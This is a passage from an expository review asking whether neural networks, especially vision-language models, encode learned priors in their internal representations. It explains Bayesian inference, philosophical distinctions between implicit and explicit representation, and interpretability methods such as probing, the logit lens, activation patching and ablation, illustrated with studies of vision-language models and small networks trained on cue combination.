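# Do the perceptual representations of neural networks contain stored priors?

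## What it means for a network to have a stored prior

An artificial neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights by running the network on many examples. These examples are never an even sample of what is possible. Photographs of strawberries nearly always show red ones, and most outdoor photographs are taken with the sun somewhere overhead. Training leaves a trace of such regularities in the weights. A *prior*, a term from statistics, is what a system expects before it takes the present input into account. A trained network's prior comes from its training data.

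Few researchers would deny that trained networks have priors in this loose sense, but it is harder to say where in the computation a prior acts. A network's *perceptual representation* is the pattern of activation that it computes from an image or a sound and passes on to the later processing that produces its answer. A prior might alter this pattern, or it might alter only the answer.

A vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that also receives images, might answer "red" when asked the colour of a ripe strawberry that someone has recoloured blue in a photograph. The activations it computed from the image may have represented a red fruit, in which case no later step could have recovered the blue. Or they may have represented a blue fruit, and the model answered from what it had learned about strawberries. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) makes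 the same distinction for visual errors in general. When a model calls a red traffic light green, for example, either it never encoded the red, or it encoded the red and failed to use it. The wrong answer is the same in both cases, but fixing the first requires a better image encoder, while fixing the second requires better use of the existing encoding.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how an expectation and a piece of evidence ought to combine. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, describe Bayesian inference as computing the probability of a hypothesis given the data, from the prior probability of the hypothesis and the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the hypothesis holds. In symbols:

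P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data)

The left-hand side is the posterior. Suppose a strawberry can only be red, with a prior of 0.95, or blue, with a prior of 0.05, and the image is 30 times as probable if the fruit is blue as if it is red. Multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 for blue and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for red. Dividing by their sum, 2.45, gives blue a posterior of about 61%. With equal priors, the same image would have put blue at 97%. If a murkier photograph favoured blue by only 10 to 1, the posterior for blue would be about 34%. "Red" would then be the better guess, so a wrong answer about a blue strawberry is not necessarily a malfunction.

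The same rule covers quantities that vary continuously. Suppose a network has to report the position of a blurred dot. In training, positions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement carries bell-shaped noise, also with variance 1. The best estimate, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, lies between the prior mean and the measurement:

estimate = prior mean + w × (measurement − prior mean), where w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

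Here w is 1/2, so a measurement of 2 yields an estimate of 1. If the noise variance rises to 3, w falls to 1/4 and the estimate falls to 0.5. With no noise, the estimate is 2. The prior therefore affects the estimate more when the measurement is noisier.

A system's answers can fit this formula even if nothing inside the system resembles it. Xue and Rahnev distinguish between Bayes' rule describing what a system achieves and the system's algorithm applying the rule, and they point out that algorithms with and without the rule can produce identical outputs. They also review studies of how confident people feel about perceptual decisions, where models without an explicit Bayesian step fit better, though they call this result preliminary.

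### Learned priors and inductive biases

Some of a network's preferences come from its architecture and training procedure rather than its data. These preferences are called *inductive bias*. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so even before training it treats an edge in the left corner like an edge in the right corner. In a finished network, inductive bias is hard to tell from a learned prior because both make the network favor some answers. The clean way to separate them is to train the same network again on different data.

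A shaded disc that is bright at the top can be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. The image is equally likely under both readings, so only a prior can decide between them. People usually see the bump, as if they assumed light from above. Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024) studied this ambiguity in *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*. They trained two copies of a network that samples possible surface shapes for a given image. Both copies learned from the same objects, but one had light directions spread evenly above and below, while the other had light from above in 80% of its images. They then drew 50 samples from each copy for a test image that looks like a dent if the light is above. The evenly trained copy gave a balanced mixture of bumps and dents, and the other gave dents more often. Since the architecture and the shapes were the same, the lighting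 in the training images must account for the difference.

One test image is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but a second comparison in the same work supports the same conclusion. Everyday objects bulge outwards more than they cave in, and Han and colleagues normally correct for this by adding a flipped copy of each training patch. Without the flipped copies, the network's answers to an image of four circles were much further from an even split between the two readings (a distance of 33.8, compared with 12.6 with the copies). Both experiments measure the network's output, so they show that it learned a prior but don't show whether the prior shaped an internal representation.

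### Shea's problem

That remaining question has a true but uninformative answer. Every internal representation in a trained network reflects stored information, because the weights that produce it reflect the training data.

The same difficulty arises in psychology, where textbooks distinguish "bottom-up" processing, which the stimulus drives, from "top-down" processing, which stored knowledge and expectations influence. In *Distinguishing Top-Down From Bottom-Up Effects*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea objects that this definition of top-down processing is far too broad. For example, a visual process might use a map of light and dark to compute where the edges of objects lie. The process embodies the information that edges tend to occur where contrast changes abruptly. This is stored knowledge about the world, but no psychologist would call its use a top-down effect, because it is just part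 of how the process works.

Shea's solution is to distinguish implicit from explicit representations by what else in the system can use the information, not by whether it is conscious. An *implicit* representation, in his terms, is a disposition to pass from one active representation to another, and it can affect later processing only through the representations it connects. An *explicit* representation is an active one that can serve as input to many further computations. The rule about contrast and edges is implicit because it affects the rest of the system only by producing representations of edges. The representation of an edge at a particular place is explicit because both object recognition and the guidance of a reaching hand can use it.

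Shea applies this to neural networks. His example is a network that classifies letters by their phonetic features, using a hidden layer where vowels and consonants occupy different regions. Its weight matrix encodes statistical facts about the training material, but no other process can take the matrix as input. The weights act only by turning one pattern of activation into the next. The patterns in both the hidden layer and the output are available to later processes.

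Every trained network stores a prior implicitly in its weights, so the presence of a prior there doesn't show that the network's perceptual representations contain one. Networks can differ in how the prior affects their activations and in whether any activation encodes the expectation itself in a form that later computations can use, and experiments can test for both.

### Is "light comes from above" stored explicitly?

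Psychologists have not settled that second point for the best-studied human prior. In *Attention and Encapsulation*, Quilty-Dunn describes two views. On the explicit view, the visual system holds a representation with roughly the content "light comes from above and slightly to the left", and the process that derives shape from shading uses it. On the implicit view, there is no such representation, and the steps of the process merely accord with the principle. Quilty-Dunn admits that it is difficult to know how to decide between them, but suggests that the assumption's malleability might be evidence for explicit storage.

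Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior*, found that active experience with a scene changes the assumption that light comes from above, and that the change carries over to a different task. Work experience seems to have a similar effect. According to *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity*, experts accustomed to aerial images lit from below had a weaker bias towards light from above than novices had, and some had the opposite bias. The group difference only just reached significance (p = 0.042, one-tailed).

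Malleability alone, however, does little to show that a prior is stored, because weights can change too. Shea's examples of implicit information include perceptual learning, such as when people get better with practice at telling vertical striped patterns apart but do not improve with horizontal ones. Transfer is better evidence of a stored prior. If several processes use one stored assumption, a change to it should affect all of them, and each person should assume about the same light direction whatever the task. The carry-over that Adams and colleagues found fits this prediction, though it would also fit a change in the weights of some early stage that both tasks share.

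Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa (2021), in *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception*, tested the prediction about light direction. Their participants judged whether a shaded hexagon bulged outwards or inwards and, separately, which of two physically identical surfaces looked darker. The researchers calculated the light direction each participant must have assumed in each task. Among 20 Japanese speakers, it was 22 degrees left of vertical in the shape task and about 1 degree in the lightness task, and a person's direction in one task did not predict their direction in the other (r = 0.05). Results were similar for a second group, in Italy, at 15 degrees left in the shape task and 1 degree right in the lightness task. This is evidence against both processes using a single assumption about light direction. It is not conclusive, because an earlier experiment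 that Kobayashi and colleagues discuss found positive correlations across three tasks, one of which asked people why the faces of an object differed in brightness rather than how dark they looked.

Orlandi argues more radically, in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, that priors are not representations at all but "mere biases" in how the visual system responds. Orlandi reserves the word "representation" for internal states that guide action, can be wrong, and can stand in for things that are absent. A system that behaves as if it were reasoning may not be reasoning. As an example, Orlandi points to Bayesian models of single retinal cells in salamanders and rabbits, since nobody supposes that these cells draw inferences.

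These psychologists all have to infer priors from behaviour. In an artificial network, researchers can read and overwrite every activation, which makes the question easier to answer, provided they are clear about what they are looking for.

### Three effects that a prior can have

Suppose that a network reports the best estimate, 1, for the dot with a measured position of 2. At least three different things could then be true of the activations that encode the dot.

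The network's representations might be finer-grained around 0 than elsewhere. Most dots in training lay near 0, so a network with limited capacity does well to use more of it there. Positions 0.0 and 0.2 would then produce clearly different activations, while 2.0 and 2.2 would produce almost the same ones. In this *sensitivity effect*, the representation distinguishes common features more finely than rare ones. Its spacing reflects the training data, but it need not represent a dot at 2 as a dot at 1.

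A stronger claim is that the representation undergoes a *content shift*. The activations for a blurred dot measured at 2 would then match those for a sharp dot measured at 1. Any later process would receive the corrected value, and the original would be lost or at least harder to recover. Similarly, the encoding of a blue strawberry would move towards that of a red one.

Alternatively, the activations may carry the value 2, perhaps with a measure of how blurred the dot was, and a later step may halve it. This is *late addition*, in which the network applies stored knowledge after it has encoded the input. In the strawberry example, the encoding still represents the strawberry as blue, and the memory of red fruit affects a later step that produces the answer.

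A network can show more than one of these effects. Only a content shift would justify the claim that the prior has changed what the network represents. A sensitivity effect changes how well the network represents the same content, and late addition leaves the perceptual representation unchanged. The network's answer alone does not establish which of the three effects occurred, so the experiments rely on probes (small classifiers that read a property from the activations) and on interventions that replace one set of activations with another.

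A claim that stored knowledge is added late has to name the activations it is late relative to, because a deep network has no definite point at which encoding is finished. Shea accepts that how directly an input drives a process is a matter of degree, and the same is true of lateness. Knowledge that is added late can be explicit or implicit. If a model retrieves "red" as an activation that several later steps can use, the stored knowledge has become explicit in Shea's sense. A fixed preference for the word "red" in the final weights would be just as late but would remain implicit.

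### The parts of a vision-language model

Most of the systems in these debates are stacks of *layers*, each of which takes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) from the layer below and computes a new one. The first part of a VLM is an *encoder*, which cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A further step, the projection, converts these vectors into *image tokens*, which are in the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the image tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the question, which stand for words or pieces of words.

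The language model is usually a transformer, a network that keeps one running vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token in the sequence. Each layer adds to this vector twice, once from a set of attention heads and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer.

*Attention heads* move information between positions. For each token, a head computes a score for every token it can read from, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. An *MLP sublayer* processes each position using only the information at that position. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), a study of how transformers use examples in their input, compares models with and without attention layers. The version with only MLP sublayers stopped improving as the number of examples grew, because solving the task depends on copying values from earlier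 positions.

Information from the image can therefore only reach the answer through attention. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) describes how to block this path. The experimenter adds minus infinity to the attention scores between chosen text positions and the image tokens, which makes those weights zero, and the remaining weights scale up to sum to 1 again. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) traces the conflict between the image and stored knowledge to particular attention heads at the last position in the sequence, where the model produces its next word.

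At that last position, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix to get one score, a *logit*, for each entry in its vocabulary. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the odds between them, and Bayes' rule is a sum when written in logarithms. For the strawberry, the prior contributes ln 19 = 2.94 in favour of red and the image contributes ln 30 = 3.40 in favour of blue. This leaves 0.46 in favour of blue, which corresponds to the 61% from before. A model could therefore give perfectly Bayesian answers by encoding the image with no trace of the prior and adding 2.94 to the logit for "red" in its last step, or by mixing in the prior at the first layer.

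Most language models use *causal masking*, which lets each token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Veikherman and colleagues note that most current VLMs place the image tokens before the question. In these models, the question cannot affect the image tokens at any layer, because every position they receive information from also comes before the question. The encoder has no access to the question either. If a user asks for the name of the fruit instead of its colour, every image-token activation stays the same. This does not hold if the question comes before the image, or if a model exempts its image tokens from the mask.

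Any effect of the question about colour, including any recall of what strawberries usually look like, can therefore arise only at the question tokens or after them. But the strawberry's shape and seeds are present in the image tokens from the start, and the mask allows them to shift the encoded colour towards red before the model processes any of the question.

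## How to test for a prior, and what each test can show

To test whether a strawberry's shape moves its encoded colour towards red, researchers can read, replace or remove a network's activations. They can also change the images the network receives or the data it learns from.

### Probing

To probe a network, a researcher freezes its weights, runs it on many inputs and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier on some of these recordings to predict a property of the input, such as an object's colour. If the classifier also succeeds on the held-out recordings, the activations contain information about the property in a form the classifier can use. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and choose the answer with the largest sum.

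A successful probe does not show where the information came from. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, lists three possibilities: the network learned it in training, the architecture preserves it even without training, or it was already plain in the input. Rahbar probed a network pretrained on brain scans to see whether its activations revealed which of six research centres had made a scan. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.948 at the deepest layer. This score is not evidence that the network learned to distinguish the centres in pretraining, because a probe on an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.956. A probe on the scan itself, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values and not passed through any network, scored 0.95.

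Both baselines, the untrained copy and the raw images, matter for any claim about a sensitivity effect. Suppose a probe separates dots near position 0 better than dots near position 2. This pattern is a trace of the training data only if neither baseline shows it. A camera that blurs the edges of the picture would produce the same pattern without any learning.

A third baseline uses shuffled labels, because a flexible probe can succeed through its own capacity. Hewitt and Liang introduced the procedure in 2019, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it. The researcher trains a second probe on the same inputs with random labels, then subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's. The difference is called *selectivity*, and it is only 5 points if accuracy is 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that, without this control,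 its analysis of six language models would have wrongly counted the answer as decodable in six cases, all from a task about the colours of objects.

Sometimes an apparent success turns out to be a failure when compared with a baseline. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, studied only the caption encodings of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions by encoding each as a single vector. In captions of up to five short sentences, they changed one spatial expression, such as "on" to "beneath", and checked whether a linear probe trained on the original captions would identify the new relation. They scored the probe by its accuracy minus chance. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on a *bag of words*, which records how often each word occurs in the caption but not the word order.

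For changes of colour, the probe on CLIP's final caption vector scored 0.312 and the bag-of-words baseline scored 0.332. For spatial relations, the scores were 0.070 and 0.372, and CLIP's score was no higher than 0.097 at any layer. The comparison shows that the vector has lost most of the information about spatial relations that the words alone would give. Without the baseline, a reader might have mistaken 0.070, which is better than chance, for evidence that the vector encodes spatial relations.

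The information lost from the caption vector is mostly still present at the position of the changed word, where Garg and Shani's probe scored 0.930 out of a possible 0.938. A probe's result therefore holds only for the positions it was applied to. Part of the loss comes from compressing several sentences into one vector. When the input was only the edited sentence, CLIP kept 52% of the baseline's score, compared with about a fifth when the input had several sentences. Garg and Shani did not probe the image encoder, so their results don't show how CLIP encodes images.

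A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) gave the vision-language model Qwen3-VL 8B diagrams of nodes joined by arrows. When asked which way an arrow pointed, the model was right 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Yet linear probes could recover the direction from its activations. Their criterion for the probes is lenient, since they count any accuracy above chance as success and report the best position at each layer. The best of many positions will often beat chance by luck.

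Their results on the colour of the arrows are stronger evidence. They replaced the activations at every image position where the probe beat chance with an average activation, then did the same at an equal number of random positions. At the start of the language model, replacing the positions the probe could read lowered accuracy by 28.8 points more than replacing random ones. The difference was 30.7 points in the middle and zero near the end. The probes could still read the colour near the end about as well as at the start, but the colour in the image tokens no longer mattered, presumably because the model had already copied what it needed to other positions.

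A failed probe is not conclusive either, because the information may be spread over several positions or encoded in a way that a linear classifier cannot extract.

A probe can also introduce its own prior, which can be mistaken for a content shift in the network. Suppose the activations for the blurred dot described earlier carry the measured position, 2. A linear probe trained on such dots to predict the true position with the smallest squared error will learn to halve the measurement. It will then output 1, so the encoding will look shifted even though the halving happens in the probe. Training the probe on sharp dots spread evenly over all positions, then applying it to blurred ones, avoids this problem. Provided that blur does not disturb the probe in some other way, the probe will now output 2 if the network encodes the measurement and 1 if the network has shifted it.

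### The logit lens

A language model already contains a readout, the output matrix that turns the last vector into logits. The *logit lens* applies this matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, to see which word the vector would favour if processing stopped there. It needs no training. Since every layer adds an update to the residual stream,

final vector = intermediate vector + sum of the updates from the remaining layers

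*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the lens amounts to setting that sum to zero. The lens also assumes that an intermediate layer encodes "red" along the same directions as the last layer does. Both assumptions can fail. For one passage of text, the lens produced nothing interpretable from the language model GPT-Neo before layer 21. In another model, BLOOM, the top word at more than half of the layers was often just the input word.

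The lens also favours certain words whatever the text is. Belrose and colleagues measured how far its average word probabilities were from the model's own, and found a gap of 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo. This bias could easily mislead a study of priors. If the lens shows "red" at layer 15 and "blue" at layer 25, the early "red" may come only from the bias of the lens, and not from an expectation that the evidence later overturned.

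Belrose and colleagues reduced this bias with the *tuned lens*, which adds a small learned translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. But the translation includes a constant that reflects the text it was fitted to, so a tuned lens would favour common words even when applied to an activation that carried no information. Like a probe, it can supply an expectation that the network has not yet applied.

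Image tokens are a harder case because the model does not have to predict a word from them. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) used an AI judge to decide whether the words a lens returned fitted the image. Across 15 VLMs, the judge found 24% of image tokens interpretable with the logit lens. Comparing each image token with the activations that words in captions produce, including those at intermediate layers, raised the figure to 68%. Failing to find "blue" with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that blue is missing from the representation.

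Finding a word can be just as ambiguous. In an example from Veikherman and colleagues, image tokens from inside a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards. Most plates are white, so the lens output does not show whether "white" came from the pixels or from the plate's shape. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, so finding it there does not show that the model's answer depends on it.

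### Activation patching

To find out whether an activation affects the answer, a researcher has to change it. *Activation patching* uses two runs of the same model. The researcher records an activation in the source run, then repeats the target run with the recorded activation in place of the original one. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, measure the effect with a *restoration score*:

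R = (Δpatched − Δtarget) / (Δsource − Δtarget)

Each Δ is the difference between the logits of two answers, for example "red" minus "blue". Suppose this difference is 4 in the source run and −2 in the target run, and the patch changes the target's value to 1. Then R = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has moved the target's value halfway to the source's. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. R can fall outside this range. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses the same formula and leaves such values as they are.

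The *flip rate* is the share of examples in which the patch changes the model's top answer. In the example, the difference moves from −2 to 1, so "red" overtakes "blue", which counts as a flip unless a third word is ahead of both. A patch that moved the difference only to −0.5 would score R = 0.25 but cause no flip, so the flip rate can miss a partial effect. An average R does not show how many answers changed.

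The meaning of either number depends on how the two runs differ. Lietzow and colleagues used the same recoloured picture in both runs and changed the question, asking for either the object's colour in the picture or its usual colour. They patched only the last token. Their comparison identifies the components that select between the seen colour and the remembered one. It cannot detect a shift in the encoded colour, because any shift before the question would be present in both runs.

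In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked VLMs whether one object was to the left or right of another. When they swapped the objects in the image, patching all the image tokens restored the original answer almost completely. When they instead swapped the objects' roles in the question, patching the image tokens restored almost nothing. This second result doesn't show that the model ignored the image tokens, because they came before the question and the patch only replaced them with identical copies.

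The effect of patching also depends on the layer. For the swapped objects, Song and colleagues found that patching worked first on the image tokens, then in deeper layers on the question words that name the objects, and finally on the last token. If patching image tokens in a late layer has no effect, the reason may just be that the information has already moved to other tokens.

Researchers also choose which pairs of runs to keep. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs photographs with their mirror images and keeps only the pairs where the model answers correctly for both images. This makes the comparison cleaner, but a study of priors that used the same filter would discard the cases where the model followed its prior instead of the image.

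A patching test for a content shift would need images of different objects in the same colour, such as a strawberry and a mug in the same ambiguous purple. If patching the strawberry's image tokens into the mug's run moved the answer towards red, the colour encoded in those tokens might have shifted. But the tokens would also carry the strawberry's shape, and a later step could add the red based on that shape, so the researcher would have to transfer only the part of the activation that encodes colour.

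### Ablation

Lietzow and colleagues describe patching as a test of sufficiency (whether a component can produce a behaviour) and *ablation* as a test of necessity (whether the behaviour disappears without the component). If two attention heads both contribute "red", each may be sufficient and neither necessary. A component may also be necessary because the model needs it to give any sensible answer, even if the component has nothing to do with colour.

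A unit's activity is an unreliable guide to whether the network needs it. In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) set different combinations of units to zero in a small network that had learned the features of 350 animals, then inferred which units had to stay on for correct answers. A unit's importance correlated with its activation (r = 0.66), but many highly active units mattered little.

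Setting an activation to zero is the simplest form of ablation, but the zero itself can disrupt the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) measured how misleading zeroing can be for registers, which are extra tokens that some image networks process alongside the patches and that correspond to no part of the image. In one network, zeroing the registers reduced classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their average, with matched noise or with the registers of other images left accuracy within about 1 point of the original. Accuracy therefore depended on the registers holding plausible values, which did not have to come from the image being classified.

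Replacing an activation with its average over ordinary pictures of strawberries may insert the expectation the researcher meant to remove, because that average represents a red strawberry. Averaging over pictures with balanced colours avoids this.

Details of the procedure can also change the result. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. The effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. With the corrected method, five heads had larger effects than random heads and other heads in the same layer, on data not used to select them. But these effects were not reliably specific to the task.

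If removing a head changes the answer for a blue strawberry from "red" to "blue" and leaves other answers unchanged, the stored colour probably depended on that head. General damage would cause many kinds of errors. Lietzow and colleagues therefore define the flip rate more narrowly for ablation than for patching, counting only changes from the expected answer to the competing one.

### Counterfactual inputs

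Accuracy on ordinary images cannot show whether a model's answer comes from the picture or from a stored prior, because both lead to the same answer. If 95% of the strawberries in a test set are red, a model that always answers "red" scores 95% without using the picture. Conversely, a model that only reports the colour in the picture also scores 95% when asked what colour strawberries usually are. Lietzow and colleagues tested five VLMs, which answered such questions correctly at least 91% of the time with ordinary pictures, but between 17.7% and 55.7% of the time with recoloured ones.

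A counterfactual image, such as a blue strawberry, conflicts with stored knowledge about the object. If the model calls the strawberry red, that knowledge has probably influenced the answer, though we can't tell from the answer at which stage. The main alternative is that the edited picture is so unlike the training images that the model encodes it badly. In that case the errors should also include "green" and "purple", whereas a prior would produce "red". Another check is to recolour objects that have no usual colour, such as mugs. If the model recognises a blue mug as blue but calls a blue strawberry red, it does not have a general problem with edited pictures.

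A correct answer does not rule out a prior. In the earlier strawberry calculation, the prior made blue less probable without changing the best answer. Researchers can detect such an effect by comparing the logits, or by fading the colour step by step and recording when the answer changes.

### Retraining on altered statistics

Retraining a copy of the network on different data changes the prior, whereas a counterfactual image changes only the evidence. Han and colleagues retrained a network this way to test a prior about the direction of the light. Retraining gives the most direct evidence that a network learned a prior, because the researcher manipulates the supposed cause. An untrained copy is a weaker comparison, since it lacks everything that training teaches, not just the regularity in question. Retraining can also test a prediction about how much the network's estimates should change.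 If the positions of the dots in training have a variance of 3 instead of 1, and the noise variance stays at 1, the weight w rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The best estimate for a measurement of 2 then rises from 1 to 1.5, and the estimate of a network that has learned the new prior should rise to match.

Random starting weights also make networks differ, so the test requires training several networks on each version of the data. Separately trained networks may not use the same unit for the same feature, so comparing their activations requires a separate probe for each network. Comparing only the outputs, as Han and colleagues did, does not show where the prior acts. Large VLMs are usually too expensive to train for this method to be practical.

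The table lists what each test can contribute to the case for each effect, assuming the controls described above.

| Test | Sensitivity effect | Content shift | Late addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Common values are easier to tell apart than rare ones, but not in an untrained copy | A probe trained on balanced, clear inputs reads a value displaced towards the usual one | The probe reads the true value although the model gives the usual answer |
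| Logit lens | Little use, because it returns words rather than fine differences | Weak evidence if the usual word appears at image tokens that should contradict it | Weak evidence if the usual word appears only in later layers |
| Activation patching | Shows whether the answer depends on the finer distinctions | Shows whether the displaced value affects the answer, if the patch transfers that value alone | Locates the layers and positions where stored knowledge changes the answer |
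| Ablation | Shows which components the finer distinctions depend on | Shows which components the displacement depends on | Removing a late component brings back the answer that fits the image |
| Counterfactual inputs | Rare values cause more errors, in no consistent direction | Errors lean towards the usual value, as they also do under late addition | Errors lean towards the usual value, as they also do under a content shift |
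| Retraining | The region of finest distinctions moves with the training data | The displacement changes with the training data | The answers change with the training data while the encoded value stays the same |

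## Networks trained on tasks with a known prior

An experimenter who generates the training data knows the prior exactly and can often calculate the best answer to each input. Small artificial tasks are therefore a good place to start looking for a prior inside a network, although they only loosely resemble ordinary perception.

### Cue combination

Suppose a network has to locate an object from two noisy signals, such as a sight and a sound. If the signals are independent, their noise follows a bell curve and every position is equally likely beforehand, the best estimate weights each signal by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance:

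estimate = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the positions the signals indicate, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances. If the first signal indicates position 10 with variance 1 and the second indicates 16 with variance 2, the estimate is (10 + 8) / (1 + 0.5) = 12. A plain average would give 13. The combined estimate has a variance of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, lower than either signal's. A bell-shaped prior enters the formula just as a signal does, with its mean as the position. The earlier calculation for the blurred dot combined one measurement and one prior in this way.

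Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained small networks on nine tasks, including cue combination. In that task, the input came from two groups of 50 simulated neurons, and each neuron fired most for its own preferred position. A *gain*, which varied from trial to trial, multiplied each group's firing rates. A higher gain made the group's signal more reliable. The network had one hidden layer of 200 units. Training reduced the squared error between its output and the true position, which was the only feedback it received.

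The trained networks came close to the ideal Bayesian observer. In one test, Orhan and Ma trained a network on only 50 examples, in which the two gains were always equal (both 5 or both 25). They then tested it with one gain up to five times the other. Its error was 10.9% larger than the ideal observer's, and it correctly shifted its weighting towards the more reliable signal. A reference model that weighted both signals equally did much worse.

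This is evidence that the networks take account of uncertainty, but it is not much evidence about priors. Positions were spread evenly over their range, so the prior has little effect on cue combination. Orhan and Ma also tested the networks on new levels of reliability, but not on a new prior.

Orhan and Ma looked for uncertainty in the hidden layer of a network trained on two signals. To add a third signal, a network would need the variance of the estimate from the first two, which the answer 12 in the example does not reveal. If the third signal indicates 18 with variance 2, the best estimate is (12 × 1.5 + 18 × 0.5) / 2 = 13.5. If the first two signals had ten times the variance, they would still give 12, but the best estimate from all three would be about 16.6. Orhan and Ma froze the trained network's hidden layer, built it into a larger network with a third input, and trained only the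 remaining weights. The larger network performed nearly as well as the ideal observer, so the frozen layer must have carried information about reliability that its original training did not require.

### Does the hidden layer only restate its input?

A hidden layer that merely copied its input would pass the same test. The raw firing rates contain everything needed to work out both the estimate and its variance, and the newly trained weights could do the work. Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, call this the "readout fallacy". A shorter version of the work, *Probabilistic representations fail to emerge in task-optimized neural networks* (2025), lists three criteria that a probabilistic representation should meet:

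- **Generalisation:** the encoding still works at levels of reliability outside the training range.
- **Invariance:** the encoding drops details of the input that make no difference to the posterior. Many firing patterns imply the same posterior, and these should produce much the same hidden activity.
- **Simplicity:** later layers can read the posterior easily, so a linear probe should do about as well as a more powerful one.

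Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks like Orhan and Ma's and probed the hidden layer. They trained a linear probe and a nonlinear probe with 512 hidden units to output the whole posterior, divided into 210 bins for cue combination. They trained another nonlinear probe to reconstruct the firing of all 100 input neurons. This reconstruction must be poor for the hidden layer to count as invariant. For comparison, they built a "copycat" network whose hidden layer was a copy of the input, and another whose hidden layer they constructed to encode the logarithm of the posterior.

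The probes recovered the posterior well from the trained networks, but they also recovered the input about as well as they did from the copycat, so the networks failed the test of invariance. The networks also did not generalise reliably. When Kalburge and Lengyel trained them on the two lowest gains and tested them on higher ones, the cue-combination network encoded about as much as a model that gets the mean right but assumes the same variance on every trial. Its answers remained fairly close to optimal, so the problem would not have been apparent from its behaviour alone.

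Simplicity is harder to judge. In cue combination, even the copycat allows a linear readout of the log posterior, so a successful linear readout from the trained network is little evidence of simplicity. Kalburge and Lengyel also used a task in which the network adds two positions, such as an object's position relative to the eye and the eye's position relative to the head. In that task, the linear probe did better on the trained network than on the copycat, but worse than on the constructed code. The gap between linear and nonlinear probes was no smaller in the trained network than in untrained networks.

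A layer of 200 units can represent 100 inputs without discarding any information, so Kalburge and Lengyel reduced the hidden layer for cue combination step by step to 6 units. Four numbers would be enough to specify the posterior, so a network that had learned to compress its input properly should still have performed well. Instead, performance fell considerably and the layer lost information about uncertainty.

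Kalburge and Lengyel also trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step, to track a drifting quantity from noisy measurements. This task bears more directly on the question of priors, because the expectation before each measurement comes from earlier measurements and must be carried forward in the activations. Orhan and Ma had argued that accurate tracking requires a network to encode both its previous estimate and how uncertain that estimate was. Kalburge and Lengyel's networks tracked accurately, but probes recovered the posterior from them less well than from either comparison network, even with only 5 hidden units.

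Invariance is a strict requirement, since a layer could compute the posterior and still keep the input. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with a weaker category, in which the posterior occupies one linear part of the layer, but they did not find that consistently either. Their results are also compatible with hidden layers that recode the input. Orhan and Ma found that in the task of adding positions, stronger input made the hidden activity sparser (r = 0.81) while its average level hardly changed, so training had recoded the reliability. Most likely, the hidden layer reformats the evidence and the output weights finish the calculation. If a network handled an informative prior this way, the result would be late addition of the prior.

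### Timing an interval

In *Bayesian Computation through Cortical Latent Dynamics* (2019), Sohn, Narain and colleagues studied a task in which the prior matters a great deal. A recurrent network receives two pulses and has to reproduce the interval between them. The intervals range from 480 to 800 milliseconds in one condition and from 800 to 1,200 in the other, and a constant input indicates which range applies. Sohn and colleagues also trained two monkeys on the task and recorded from their frontal cortex.

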